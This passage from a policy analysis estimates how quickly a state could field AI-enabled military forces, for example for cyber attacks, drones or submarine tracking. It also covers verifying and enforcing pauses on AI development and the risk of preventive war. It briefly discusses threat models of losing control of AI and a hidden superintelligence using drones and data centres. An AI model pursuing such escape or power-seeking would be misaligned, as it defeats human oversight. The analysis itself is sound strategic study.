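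That example is about science, and an attacker would still have to build the sensors and put them in orbit or in the ocean. History suggests that determined governments and companies can beat the 12-year average. The US Navy started its Polaris submarine missile programme in late 1956 and sent the first armed boat on patrol in November 1960. It saved time by lengthening an attack submarine that was already under construction. SpaceX launched its first 60 Starlink satellites in May 2019 and had launched about 1,000 by January 2021. Radar satellites able to track ships or missile launchers would be harder to make than Starlink's communications satellites, but once a design and a factory exist, launching a large fleet can take less than two years.

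### Whether AI will shorten the later steps

Many people who study military change think organisations, not technology, set its pace. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that armed forces adopt an innovation slowly if it is expensive or forces them to reorganise. Britain, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to build their fleets around it.

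Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He holds that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by training enough ordinary engineers to spread it widely, even if another country invented it. If Ding is right, a rival with a slightly weaker model but more people able to use it could field AI forces first.

Producing hardware does not guarantee that anyone can use it. GAO reported in 2026 that the US Army had made thousands of augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, but after eight years and three attempts to acquire them, the programme had not delivered an operational capability. The headset is a hard case because soldiers have to wear it in close combat, which demands much more of them than using a model that runs in a data centre.

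Others argue that AI will speed up the work itself. In an example from Generous and colleagues, six experts looking for a new code-breaking method, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of more than a million dollars. AI could generate and test 1,000 candidate algorithms within minutes for a few hundred dollars, so it would be worth using even if each attempt had a much smaller chance of success.

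This works best when checking an answer is cheap. A computer can quickly check a proposed way to break a code, but the only sure way to check a submarine detector is to look for submarines with it. AI can therefore shorten design much more than sea trials, shipbuilding or crew training. If AI makes a share s of a programme k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the new length is

new time = old time × (1 − s + s/k)

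For a 12-year programme in which AI makes some of the work ten times as fast, this gives the following results.

| Share of the programme that AI speeds up | New length |
|---|---|
| 25% | 9.3 years |
| 50% | 6.6 years |
| 80% | 3.4 years |
| 95% | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 1.2 years |

Getting from 12 years to less than two requires AI to speed up almost everything, including factory work and testing. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of military progress in a decade assumes that robots will do this. A milder forecast needs only rapid economic growth. According to Pruet and colleagues, Epoch AI's model has AI doubling the world's productivity in three years, or about 26 per cent growth a year, if human-level AI needs a training run 2,500 times larger than the biggest so far. If better methods count towards that increase and cut the computing needed sixfold each year, they alone would provide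 it in a little over four years. The forecast depends on the assumed size of the training run, and economy-wide growth would not speed up every shipyard equally.

For the next few years, the evidence favours the adoption view for anything that needs new hardware or large changes in how forces fight. The evidence is weaker for cyber attack, where the model can build its own tools and few people have to change how they work. AI agents may also take over some of the integration work that now slows other systems. Signs of this, such as a military connecting a new model to its networks in days, would be a reason to shorten the estimates.

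### Ranges for each kind of force

Each range in this table starts on the day the state has a sufficiently capable model and applies only if the state already has what the second column lists. "Measured" means someone timed the step, "estimated" means the range comes from official plans or similar past cases, and "guessed" means the range is based on judgement.

| Force | What the state already has | Fielding time | Basis |
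|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on a small, hardened network with no active defenders | A model without safeguards | 5–43 hours | Measured: AISI's fastest run and the slower Astra model's median |
| Cyber attack on a rival's military network | A skilled cyber unit and some knowledge of the network | 3–18 months | Guessed |
| Intelligence analysis on classified networks | Secure data centres and a willing supplier | 1–18 months | Estimated: Hegseth's target and the GPT-4 delay |
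| Targeting that commanders rely on | The model running on classified networks | 6–24 months | Guessed |
| AI upgrade for existing drones | A large fleet with suitable computers | 3–12 months | Guessed |
| A million new drones and units to use them | A small drone industry | 2–5 years | Estimated: US Army goal and the Pentagon's faster acquisition route |
| Satellites and undersea sensors to track submarines and launchers | Finished designs and launch capacity | 2–5 years | Estimated: Starlink and the faster acquisition route |
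| New interceptors or submarines | Working factories and shipyards | 4–12 years or more | Estimated: Polaris, the Columbia class and GAO's average |

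## Published estimates of AI breakout time

The published figures for AI breakout time all come from proposals to pause or limit AI development. They estimate how long a state that secretly broke an agreement would need to pull ahead, because the other parties would have to notice and respond within that time. The estimates range from a few months to more than a decade. Much of the difference comes from different starting points and end points, and none of the estimates separately adds the time a state would need to field a force.

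### A pause modelled on the Iran agreement

The closest parallel to nuclear breakout time is in an essay published online in September 2026, ahead of a planned summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. The essay proposes setting a breakout time first and working backwards to the limits, as the negotiators of the JCPOA did, whereas many proposals for a pause name a model or an amount of computing power that nobody may exceed. The most capable permitted model would have to be weak enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to reach dangerous AI. The essay defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help, or AI that could help someone attack people with a biological weapon.

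The author expects the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI to take less time than the fifth before it, because better models speed up work on their successors. A permitted model could therefore be harmless itself but still let a cheating state reach dangerous AI quickly.

The author asks for two to three years to be confident of at least one, which would give slow institutions time to react. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. In both examples, the estimate is three times too long. An error of that size would cut a two-year target to eight months, so only the top of the range meets the author's condition. The error could be larger. Under the ranges given earlier for computing power, a 12-month estimate based on a three-month-old model could shrink to three months, and the same error would cut three years to nine months.

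Meeting the target would require reversing some AI progress, because the author thinks AI companies are only one to two years from fully self-improving AI. The author suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author estimates that this would set developers back only six to eight months, to the level of the best models with downloadable weights. The breakout time would then be roughly 18 to 32 months, and limits on chips would have to provide the rest.

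The proposal treats capability and chips as interchangeable, much as the JCPOA's negotiators traded uranium stocks against centrifuges. In one example, permitting GPT-6 with a cap of N chips might give the same breakout time as permitting only the weaker Fable 5.0 with a cap of 2N. The limits would also change. If someone leaked a training method that was 20 per cent more efficient, the body overseeing the pause might withdraw the strongest permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone released a model above the limit, the cap on chips would fall.

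The faster methods improve, the faster the chip cap would have to fall. If the operations needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for recent years, the cap would have to halve every four to five months to keep the breakout time constant. The author expects a ban on efficiency research to stop most of that progress, so the scheme depends on enforcing the ban.

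The two to three years are a requirement, and the author doesn't calculate how long a team starting from any particular model would take. For Iran, the American nuclear laboratories could model whether proposed limits met the one-year requirement.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, is the nearest thing to a breakout-time model for AI. It models a leading country that pauses and a follower, six months behind, that secretly keeps going. Gan studies the follower's catch-up time, which is how long it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

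The follower advances by doing its own research, at a pace a, and by learning from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap each month. If G is the gap, it shrinks by a + d·G a month. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d)·e^(−dt) − a/d

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = (1/d) ln(1 + u), where u = d·G₀/a

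Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9 and diffusion closes 13.2 per cent of the gap each month, T is ln(4.9)/0.132, or 12 months, twice the follower's original six-month lag. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to learn from the leader, so the follower covers the last stretch mostly by its own research. A follower that kept up the same initial speed through its own research alone would catch up in six months.

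Gan assumed the 12-month figure and a lag of four to eight months, taking both from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and then calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent.

| Follower's lag | Share of the gap diffusion closes each month | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24% | 94% |
| 6 months | 13% | 80% |
| 8 months | 7% | 58% |

Nobody has measured these shares directly. They are what would have to be true for a follower with that lag to need 12 months.

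Gan calculates how the 12 months shrink during a pause in which both countries stop improving their models but keep building data centres. In the full version of the model, total computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips with which to close the same gap.

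| When the follower starts cheating | Main case | Half the leader's compute, no diffusion | Equal compute, no diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 months | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.4 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |

A follower with equal compute needs 4.4 months to cover a six-month lag because it repeats work that the leader did with fewer chips. In the main case, adding chips shortens the time less, because most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, which extra chips don't speed up.

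The follower in the main case is very weak on its own, producing as much research as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would. If most of China's progress comes from distilling American models, the main case is a fair approximation of China. If not, China's catch-up time would be closer to those in the right-hand columns.

### Why Gan's agreement fails after month 18.9

If the follower cheats, the leader can restart in time only if detecting the cheating and restarting together take less time than the follower needs to catch up, or less than the time left in the pause if that is shorter. Because the catch-up time shrinks during the pause, a fixed standard for detection stops working. Detecting a violation within ten months is fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so the leader would find out after being overtaken.

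Gan then asks when both governments would agree to pay for enough monitoring. He assigns each outcome a value to a government in invented units: 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race, and 3.2 for cheating without the other side responding in time. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other side restarts and both governments get the value of a race.

Suppose inspectors make an average of m findings a month when a country is cheating, and the other country has w months in which a finding would still be useful. The chance that the cheating goes unnoticed throughout that window is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

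3.2·e^(−mw) + 1.0·(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5, so m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w

Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring is sufficient only while the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that 18.9 months into the pause.

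The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. The date would be earlier, at month 10.9, if restarting were delayed by two months or if chips doubled every three months instead of six. It would be later, at month 25.5, if both countries also committed to the same amount of safety research, because restraint would become more valuable.

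Gan states that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence and that the date depends on its inputs. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from any growth in the follower's research capacity while the gap stays fixed.

In this model, the monitoring required to deter cheating would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheating follower in time at the start of the pause. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if the two governments spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, a cheating government would still succeed about half the time. Reducing its chances to 10 per cent would require each country to spend more than three times what it gains from restraint.

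The threat to restart must also be credible. The payoffs above assume that a race is dangerous but tolerable. In Gan's main scenario, racing carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 per cent for a three-year mutual pause. The leader would therefore at first rather stay paused and lose its lead than race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After six months of safety research, the risk of racing falls enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

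### An overtaken leader can still finish first

Gan treats being overtaken as a strategic loss, but points out that the calibration doesn't establish this. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36-month pause, the follower passes the leader's frozen level after 12 months. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.

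The leader can do this because its chips have increased 64-fold during the pause, which makes its research eight times as fast. The follower has passed the leader and can no longer learn from it, which was the follower's main source of progress. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. By Gan's figures, by the time the leader restarted, the follower would have covered only about a fifth of the distance from the paused level to AI that surpasses human scientists.

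If breakout means getting to the most powerful AI first, the follower in this case never breaks out. But it holds a small lead for at least two years, and whether that matters depends on what it can do with slightly better models in that time. Based on the fielding times estimated earlier, two years could be enough for cyber operations or for upgrading a large drone fleet, but probably not for building the sensors and interceptors needed to threaten a nuclear force.

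### A hidden project under Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose 2025 scenario about runaway AI ended badly for humanity, published a recommended alternative called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized its advice as slowing everything down. In the scenario, the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029, let AI improve gradually, halt progress in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts, and build superintelligence in 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* puts superintelligence in 2030 without an agreement.

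Under Plan A, both countries declare their chips and put them in data centres that the other side can inspect. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the project expects inspectors to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The breakout question is what a state could do with the chips inspectors miss.

In the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. Other figures from the project behind the scenario are higher. Its median estimate of what China could hide is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance of detection. Alexander reports that a state using 1.5 per cent of the world's total, or three million, to build the most dangerous military AI it could would need "somewhere north of a decade"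 to reach an intelligence explosion (a burst of very fast progress once AI is doing the AI research) and a decisive strategic advantage.

Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power provides a rough check. The table compares each hidden project with the 100 million H100-equivalents that the rest of the world uses for research.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of research compute | Research speed | Time to do one year of the world's research |
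|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 7% | 14 years |
| 1.5 million | 1.5% | 12% | 8 years |
| 3 million | 3% | 17% | 6 years |

These times are of the same order of magnitude as the project's estimate, but they depend heavily on the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. If the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the project with 500,000 chips would need about five years instead of 14. The table is also based on the assumptions that the hidden project learns nothing from anyone else and that no one's stock of chips grows.

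The AI Futures Project designed Plan A to keep a hidden project from learning much. Because better training methods leak and chips don't, both countries in the scenario improve their AI mainly by adding chips and slow the search for better methods. They also make publicly released models bad at AI research, so that a hidden project gets less help from them. By 2040, governments in the scenario are confident that no hidden project exists, because lie detection and methods for checking what data centres are doing have improved.

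The agreement's starting date also matters. In Plan A, Thomas Larsen and his colleagues have the agreement begin about a year before AI can automate the engineering work of AI research. If governments waited until after AI could do that work, the same hidden chips would be far more dangerous, because the project using them would start with models that could do much of its research.

### Objections to the estimate for Plan A

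Much of the criticism concerns algorithmic progress. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, making inspections of large data centres useless. The commenter wanted legal limits on publishing such research. Plan A would do nearly the opposite, requiring companies to publish how they train their models. Another commenter replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having more computing power, so a small hidden project could not use most of it.

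The scenario contains an example of the danger. In 2031 a Chinese company finds early signs of a way for AI to keep learning after its release, and publishes them as the rules require. Some people worry that the discovery would greatly help any covert project. The two presidents argue about it and eventually ban the technique, but by then everyone has read about it.

Another objection is that regulators cannot control methods well. One commenter imagined an American agency with 200 staff assessing an Indian company's vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, while academics emailed the agency about a biased European AI and an ocean data centre that was harming fish. In this scenario, European and American companies copied the method before the agency understood that it had made models smarter. The commenter doubted that governments could slow progress in methods by more than a factor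 of two.

If that is right, and the operations needed for a given capability would otherwise fall sixfold a year, they would still fall about 2.4-fold a year. Over the five years of Plan A's pause, they would fall nearly 90-fold, so a hidden project that could learn the new methods would end the pause with the equivalent of nearly 90 times its original chips. An estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on governments controlling methods much better than this commenter expects.

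Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if the agreement collapsed after years of building data centres, countries might race with ten or even 100 times as much computing power as before. By the square-root rule, ten times the computing power would shorten a 12-month dash to less than four months, and 100 times would shorten it to just over one month. To address this, Plan A would make the new data centres easy to destroy, for example by building American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a collapse would return both sides roughly to where they started.

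Some critics would rather destroy the chip industry than let it grow. One estimated that if governments destroyed the chip factories and the machines that equip them, rebuilding the supply chain and retraining the most advanced AI would take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo replied that a hidden project with 100,000 chips matters little when everyone else has hundreds of millions, but could matter a great deal when nobody else has any. In his example, such a project spends the 2030s improving its methods ten- or 100-fold and by 2040 is only a few years from automating AI research. The critic thought that spies would probably discover the project and that most chips break after about five years of use. Both agree that the danger from a hidden stock of chips depends on how many chips everyone else has. Nuclear breakout is different, because enough hidden uranium for a bomb is equally useful whether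 or not other countries have uranium.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that radar can detect a missile launch, while the evidence of an intelligence explosion would be expert opinion, and experts often disagree. Its author also doubts that China would accept such intrusive inspections, since China may not believe it is falling behind. One of the scenario's writers conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but thought the United States would then have more.

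### Treaties without an end date, and notice to leave

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted the full text of a treaty that would put off superintelligence until people can develop it safely, however long that takes. MIRI accepts that the treaty would give up the American lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but it thinks a race would be worse.

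Gan's results suggest that giving up the lead would also make the treaty harder to enforce. A country that cheats from six months behind has to catch up first, which gives the other side time to respond, but if the two countries are level, whoever cheats is ahead at once. Gan therefore measures breakout time as how long a cheating country would need to build a decisive lead over an equal rival. If a decisive lead means 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can hold for 12.4 months, and if it means six months of progress, the agreement can never start. A treaty that lasts decades would have to stop the growth in chips or make monitoring much cheaper, because breakout time otherwise shrinks towards zero.

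A state might also leave a treaty openly. A July 2026 paper on exit terms bases the notice a departing state must give on the time needed to build a data centre, four to 12 months. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. Construction time is a sensible measure if the state would need a new data centre to train a dangerous model. It overstates the warning time if the state already has large data centres serving customers, because it could switch those chips to training much sooner. The notice period would then be better based on the state's Compute Mobilization Latency, the time it needs to redirect existing chips.

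### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Starting point | End point | Time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause modelled on the JCPOA | The most capable permitted model | AI that improves itself or enables a biological attack | 2–3 years, as a requirement | The true time is at least a third of the estimate |
| Gan, main case | A follower six months behind a paused leader | The leader's paused level | 12 months, falling to 5.7 after two years | Most of the follower's progress comes from the leader |
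| Gan, equal compute | The same | The same | 4.4 months, falling to 1.2 after two years | The follower uses as many chips as the leader |
| Plan A | A hidden project with up to 1.5% of the world's chips | An intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage | More than a decade | Inspectors control the other chips, and methods spread slowly |
| Exit terms | Notice of withdrawal | A new data centre | 4–12 months | The departing state has to build one |

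The largest disagreement is between Gan's breakout estimate of months and Plan A's estimate of a decade. Gan's model assumes that the cheating country secretly runs its whole national programme, while Plan A assumes that it has only the small fraction of chips that inspectors missed. Breakout estimates for Iran similarly depended on whether the analyst counted all the centrifuges at the declared plants or a single hidden cascade. Plan A's estimate is the better starting point if inspections are expected to work, and Gan's is better if there are no inspections.

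The estimates are also less independent than they look. Gan's six-month lag, 12-month catch-up time and 75 per cent risk of catastrophe for a full-speed leader all come from the AI Futures Project, so Gan's main case cannot confirm that group's judgement. The September essay's target of two to three years is not based on a calculation. Most of these estimates would improve with better measurements of how much followers learn from leaders and how much research speed rises with computing power.

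All five rows give the time to a capability or to the means of producing one. Only Plan A's end point includes a decisive advantage, and Alexander's account treats that advantage as following from the intelligence explosion, giving no separate figure for building or deploying weapons. This suits Kokotajlo's main concern, which is losing control of AI. He ranked it as the greatest danger, ahead of a world war, in an interview with Lawfare, and people could lose control as soon as a sufficiently capable model exists.

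An estimate of military warning time also has to include the time needed to field a capability. In Gan's main case, a follower that starts cheating two years into a pause takes 5.7 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If the follower then needed three to 18 months to prepare an attack on a rival's military network, the total would be about nine months to two years. Fielding new interceptors could take more than four years, unless the follower had started on the hardware before it had the model.

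One critic of Plan A similarly argued that if the owners of a hidden superintelligence had to build robots, then factories, then a drone army, other countries would probably see the construction and could bomb it. But the critic thought this protection would be weak under Plan A, because the world would already be full of robots, drones and data centres that a hidden AI could use. Plan A allows economies to double every year in the 2030s, so a state that broke out then could field a force much faster than one that broke out in 2026.

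## From breakout time to usable warning

A rival's breakout time matters to other governments only in comparison with how quickly they can act. They have to notice the breakout, agree on what it means, choose a response and wait for it to work. If that takes longer than the breakout, they will be too late even if their estimate of the breakout time was exactly right.

### Detection in time to respond

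American officials have applied a test of this kind to arms treaties since the 1970s. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union, they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The Reagan administration adopted a stricter standard, "effective verification", which also covered violations that called only for a political response. It believed that the Soviet Union might break rules even when this brought no military gain, and that tolerating such violations would hurt the United States politically.

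Arms controllers usually link the test to Paul Nitze, a Reagan administration adviser and negotiator. In 1988 Nitze testified in support of the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. He said the treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States getting some sign of it.

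Passing this test requires good sensors, a decision about what counts as militarily significant, and a response that comes soon enough to matter. For AI, that decision means choosing a threshold. The Congressional Research Service describes judging the evidence as essentially a political process. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts thought their government would not respond even to Soviet violations it had detected, because it lacked either the military means or the will.

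The strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in a 1961 essay, "After Detection—What?" The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* applies the essay to Iran. Perkovich and Acton (2010) argued in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* that enforcement would be harder than verification in a world without nuclear weapons. Ifft (2014) wrote in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* that the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

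The INF Treaty later became an example of a slow response to warning. Its inspections ended in 2001, and American officials became aware of a problem with Russian compliance after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow from 2013, and Russia denied any violation. Washington called a meeting of the treaty's special commission in October 2016. By 2018 the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy the disputed missile, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) notes. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, six years after it first complained. Withdrawal did not stop the missile, and Russia had it in the field before any military response could take effect. Governments might move faster against a graver threat, but this case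 is a reason to doubt estimates that allow them only a few weeks.

### The sum

The time a government has to spare is

margin = breakout time − detection lag − time to assess and decide − time for a countermeasure to take effect

Breakout time and detection lag start at the same moment, so warning time is breakout time minus detection lag. The government uses part of this warning time to decide and part to wait for its countermeasure to work. The time left over is the margin, and the countermeasure works before the rival succeeds only if the margin is positive.

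Suppose a state needs seven months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and other governments take three months to recognise the dash and another three to agree on a response. Bombing the plant within days would leave a margin of about one month, while sanctions that take a year to work would leave a margin of minus 11 months. The state's breakout time is the same in both cases, so an analyst must specify the countermeasure to calculate the margin.

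For AI, breakout time in this sum includes fielding time, because a military estimate has to end with a force in use.

### Two forces compared

If the clock starts on the day a rival has a sufficiently capable model, whether trained or stolen, breakout time equals fielding time, which depends on the capability being fielded. A cyberattack able to disable another state's military network would take three to 18 months to prepare. A network of satellites and undersea sensors able to track another state's submarines and mobile launchers would take two to five years. A rival with that network and enough accurate weapons could threaten the other state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

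The lags in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI. The defender counters the cyber attack by isolating or replacing the vulnerable parts of the network, and counters the sensors by deploying decoys and jammers and changing how submarines and launchers move.

| Input | Cyber attack on a military network | Sensors that track submarines and launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 3–18 months | 24–60 months |
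| Detection lag | 1–12 months | 3–18 months |
| Time to assess and decide | 1–6 months | 3–24 months |
| Time for the countermeasure to take effect | 1–6 months | 6–24 months |

The sensors have a longer detection lag at the low end because the rival has to design and build them before it launches anything. Their decision time is also longer because governments tend to put off decisions about threats that are years away.

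| Case | Margin for the cyber attack | Margin for the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Longest breakout, shortest lags | 18 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 15 months | 60 − 3 − 3 − 6 = 48 months |
| Middle of every range | 10.5 − 6.5 − 3.5 − 3.5 = −3 months | 42 − 10.5 − 13.5 − 15 = 3 months |
| Shortest breakout, longest lags | 3 − 12 − 6 − 6 = −21 months | 24 − 18 − 24 − 24 = −42 months |

If every value in each range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, the margin is negative about 69 per cent of the time for the cyber attack and 42 per cent of the time for the sensors. The sensors take about four times as long to field, but the defender's chances are only modestly better because a slower response uses up much of the extra time. If the rival also needed new interceptors, which would take four to 12 years, the defender would have much more time.

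### Which input matters most

The calculation only adds and subtracts its inputs, so the input with the widest range changes the margin most. For both forces that input is breakout time, which changes the margin by 15 months for the cyber attack and 36 months for the sensors. The cyber range is also a guess. An analyst who wants a better estimate should therefore start with the breakout range.

With middle lags, the margin turns negative if the rival can prepare its cyber attack in less than 13.5 months or field its sensors in less than 39 months. With the shortest lags, the defender is never late. It would break even against the fastest cyber attack and have a year to spare against the fastest sensors.

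A government can do little to slow a rival that already has the model, but it can shorten its own lags. For the cyber attack, the detection lag has the widest range of the three lags, at 11 months. Halving its middle value would bring the margin from minus three months to roughly zero. Preparing the response in advance would help more. If the government has already agreed on what will trigger a response and has replacement equipment ready, deciding and acting might take a month each, and the margin would rise to two months.

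Decision time is the most important lag for the sensors. Cutting it from 13.5 months to three would raise the margin from three months to 13.5. If governments took six years to decide, as the United States did over the INF Treaty, the delay would exceed the longest breakout time in the table.

The estimates of how long countermeasures take could be too short. Pruet and colleagues give the example of quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. Peter Shor published the method in 1994, but the American standards institute NIST did not announce a competition for replacement codes until 2015, and organisations need many years to adopt new ones.

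If the rival still has to train its model, breakout time is longer, but the margin grows only if outsiders detect the training before it ends. Suppose training takes 12 months and outsiders notice nothing until the model is finished. The detection lag then also grows by 12 months, and the margin for the cyber attack stays at minus three.

### What outsiders could see

The detection lag is especially uncertain for AI because the work could leave few traces. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI will make important scientific discoveries in a data centre "with minimal observability". They argue that science has until now needed people, which has made it slow, expensive and partly visible to rivals. If thousands of copies of a model did the research instead, a rival's spies would have no new laboratory to photograph and few scientists to follow, and the data centre might also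 be serving ordinary customers.

AI could also uncover secrets without stealing them. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before other researchers found it independently and published it. Pruet and colleagues point out that a good enough AI could work out a secret algorithm or a trick of weapons physics in the same way. The state that held the secret would have no break-in to detect.

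Even physical weapons programmes have stayed hidden for a long time. Ifft notes that inspectors basically discovered Iraq's extensive illegal nuclear work only when they gained access after the 1991 Gulf War. A dissident group exposed Iran's secret enrichment, and a leak that killed people living nearby exposed illegal Soviet production of anthrax. Outsiders can also wrongly conclude that a programme exists. In 2003, false claims from a source called "Curveball" helped persuade American officials that Iraq had weapons it did not have. If the same errors happen with AI, an analyst could get the detection lag wrong by years or report a dash that never happened.

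A physical build-up gives better warning. The physicist Allan Krass explains that a breakout in violation of a treaty works only if the new capability is militarily significant and stays secret until the violator uses it. A force that needs hundreds of satellites in orbit, sensors across an ocean and trials against real submarines is difficult to keep secret. The violator could hide some of this by building special facilities and testing less, but the Congressional Research Service points out that concealment raises costs and can leave the violator less confident in its weapons.

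The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked partly for this reason. Its main limits covered launchers and radars that satellites could easily see (Thielmann 2010, *New START Verification*). When the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty, the United States detected it and got Moscow to dismantle it through sustained diplomatic pressure.

This advantage disappears if the hardware is already in place. A state could launch radar satellites for shipping or weather, then use a new model to find submarines in their data. Outsiders would have seen every launch without recognising a dash, and because the last step would be a software update, the margin would be closer to the one for the cyber attack. Analysts should therefore track a rival's satellites, drones and undersea sensors before it has the model, and ask what a better model would let it do with them.

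### When an estimate invites an attack

Governments that believe an estimate may attack because of it. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its position to get worse if it waits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not do so, and it has lived with a nuclear-armed China since China tested its first bomb in 1964.

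The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled this choice in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, one state can work on a bomb while another observes its efforts and progress imperfectly. The observing state is most tempted to attack when it believes the other is close to succeeding, so a wrong estimate of the other's progress can cause a war.

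A simpler calculation shows how the estimate enters the decision. Let p be the chance that the rival succeeds before the government's next opportunity to act, L the loss if it does, W the cost of attacking now, and q the chance that the attack stops the rival. Waiting has an expected loss of pL. Attacking costs W and leaves an expected loss of (1 − q)pL. Attacking looks better if

p > W / (qL)

If war would be a fifth as bad as losing to the rival, and the attack would work half the time, the government would be tempted to attack once p exceeded 40 per cent. If war would be half as bad as losing, with the same chance of success, p would have to exceed 100 per cent, so attacking would never make sense. A rival with nuclear weapons can make W very large, so even an alarming estimate may not justify attacking it.

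The value of p, the chance that the rival succeeds before the government's next review, depends on how the analyst reports the breakout time. If the next review is in six months and the analyst reports a breakout time of 12 months, p appears to be zero. If the analyst instead reports a range of three to 18 months, with all values equally likely, p is 20 per cent. Reporting a range is more honest, but it can also make an attack look more attractive.

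This problem gets worse with time. After 12 months without success, only the last six months of the range remain, and the government would conclude that the rival is certain to succeed before the next review. This assumes that the rival is dashing. If there is only a 50 per cent chance of that, the original 20 per cent falls to 10. Normally, the longer a government watches without seeing any sign of a dash, the less likely it should consider one. But if it expects a dash inside a data centre to be invisible, seeing no sign of one should not reassure it.

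The state that might be attacked has a choice too. In Pruet and colleagues' two-state example, the leader in AI can race ahead or sign an agreement that preserves rough parity. But AI is valuable even without military use, so the leader wants to keep its lead whether its gains come gradually or suddenly. The state that is behind therefore can't tell from the leader's progress whether the leader is planning an attack.

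Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war is especially plausible if a rival won't, or can't, credibly promise not to use advanced AI to dominate others. A leading state that wants to avoid attack would have to let others verify its promise. This is difficult because AI has no step as clear as making a bomb core that a state could visibly refrain from taking.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

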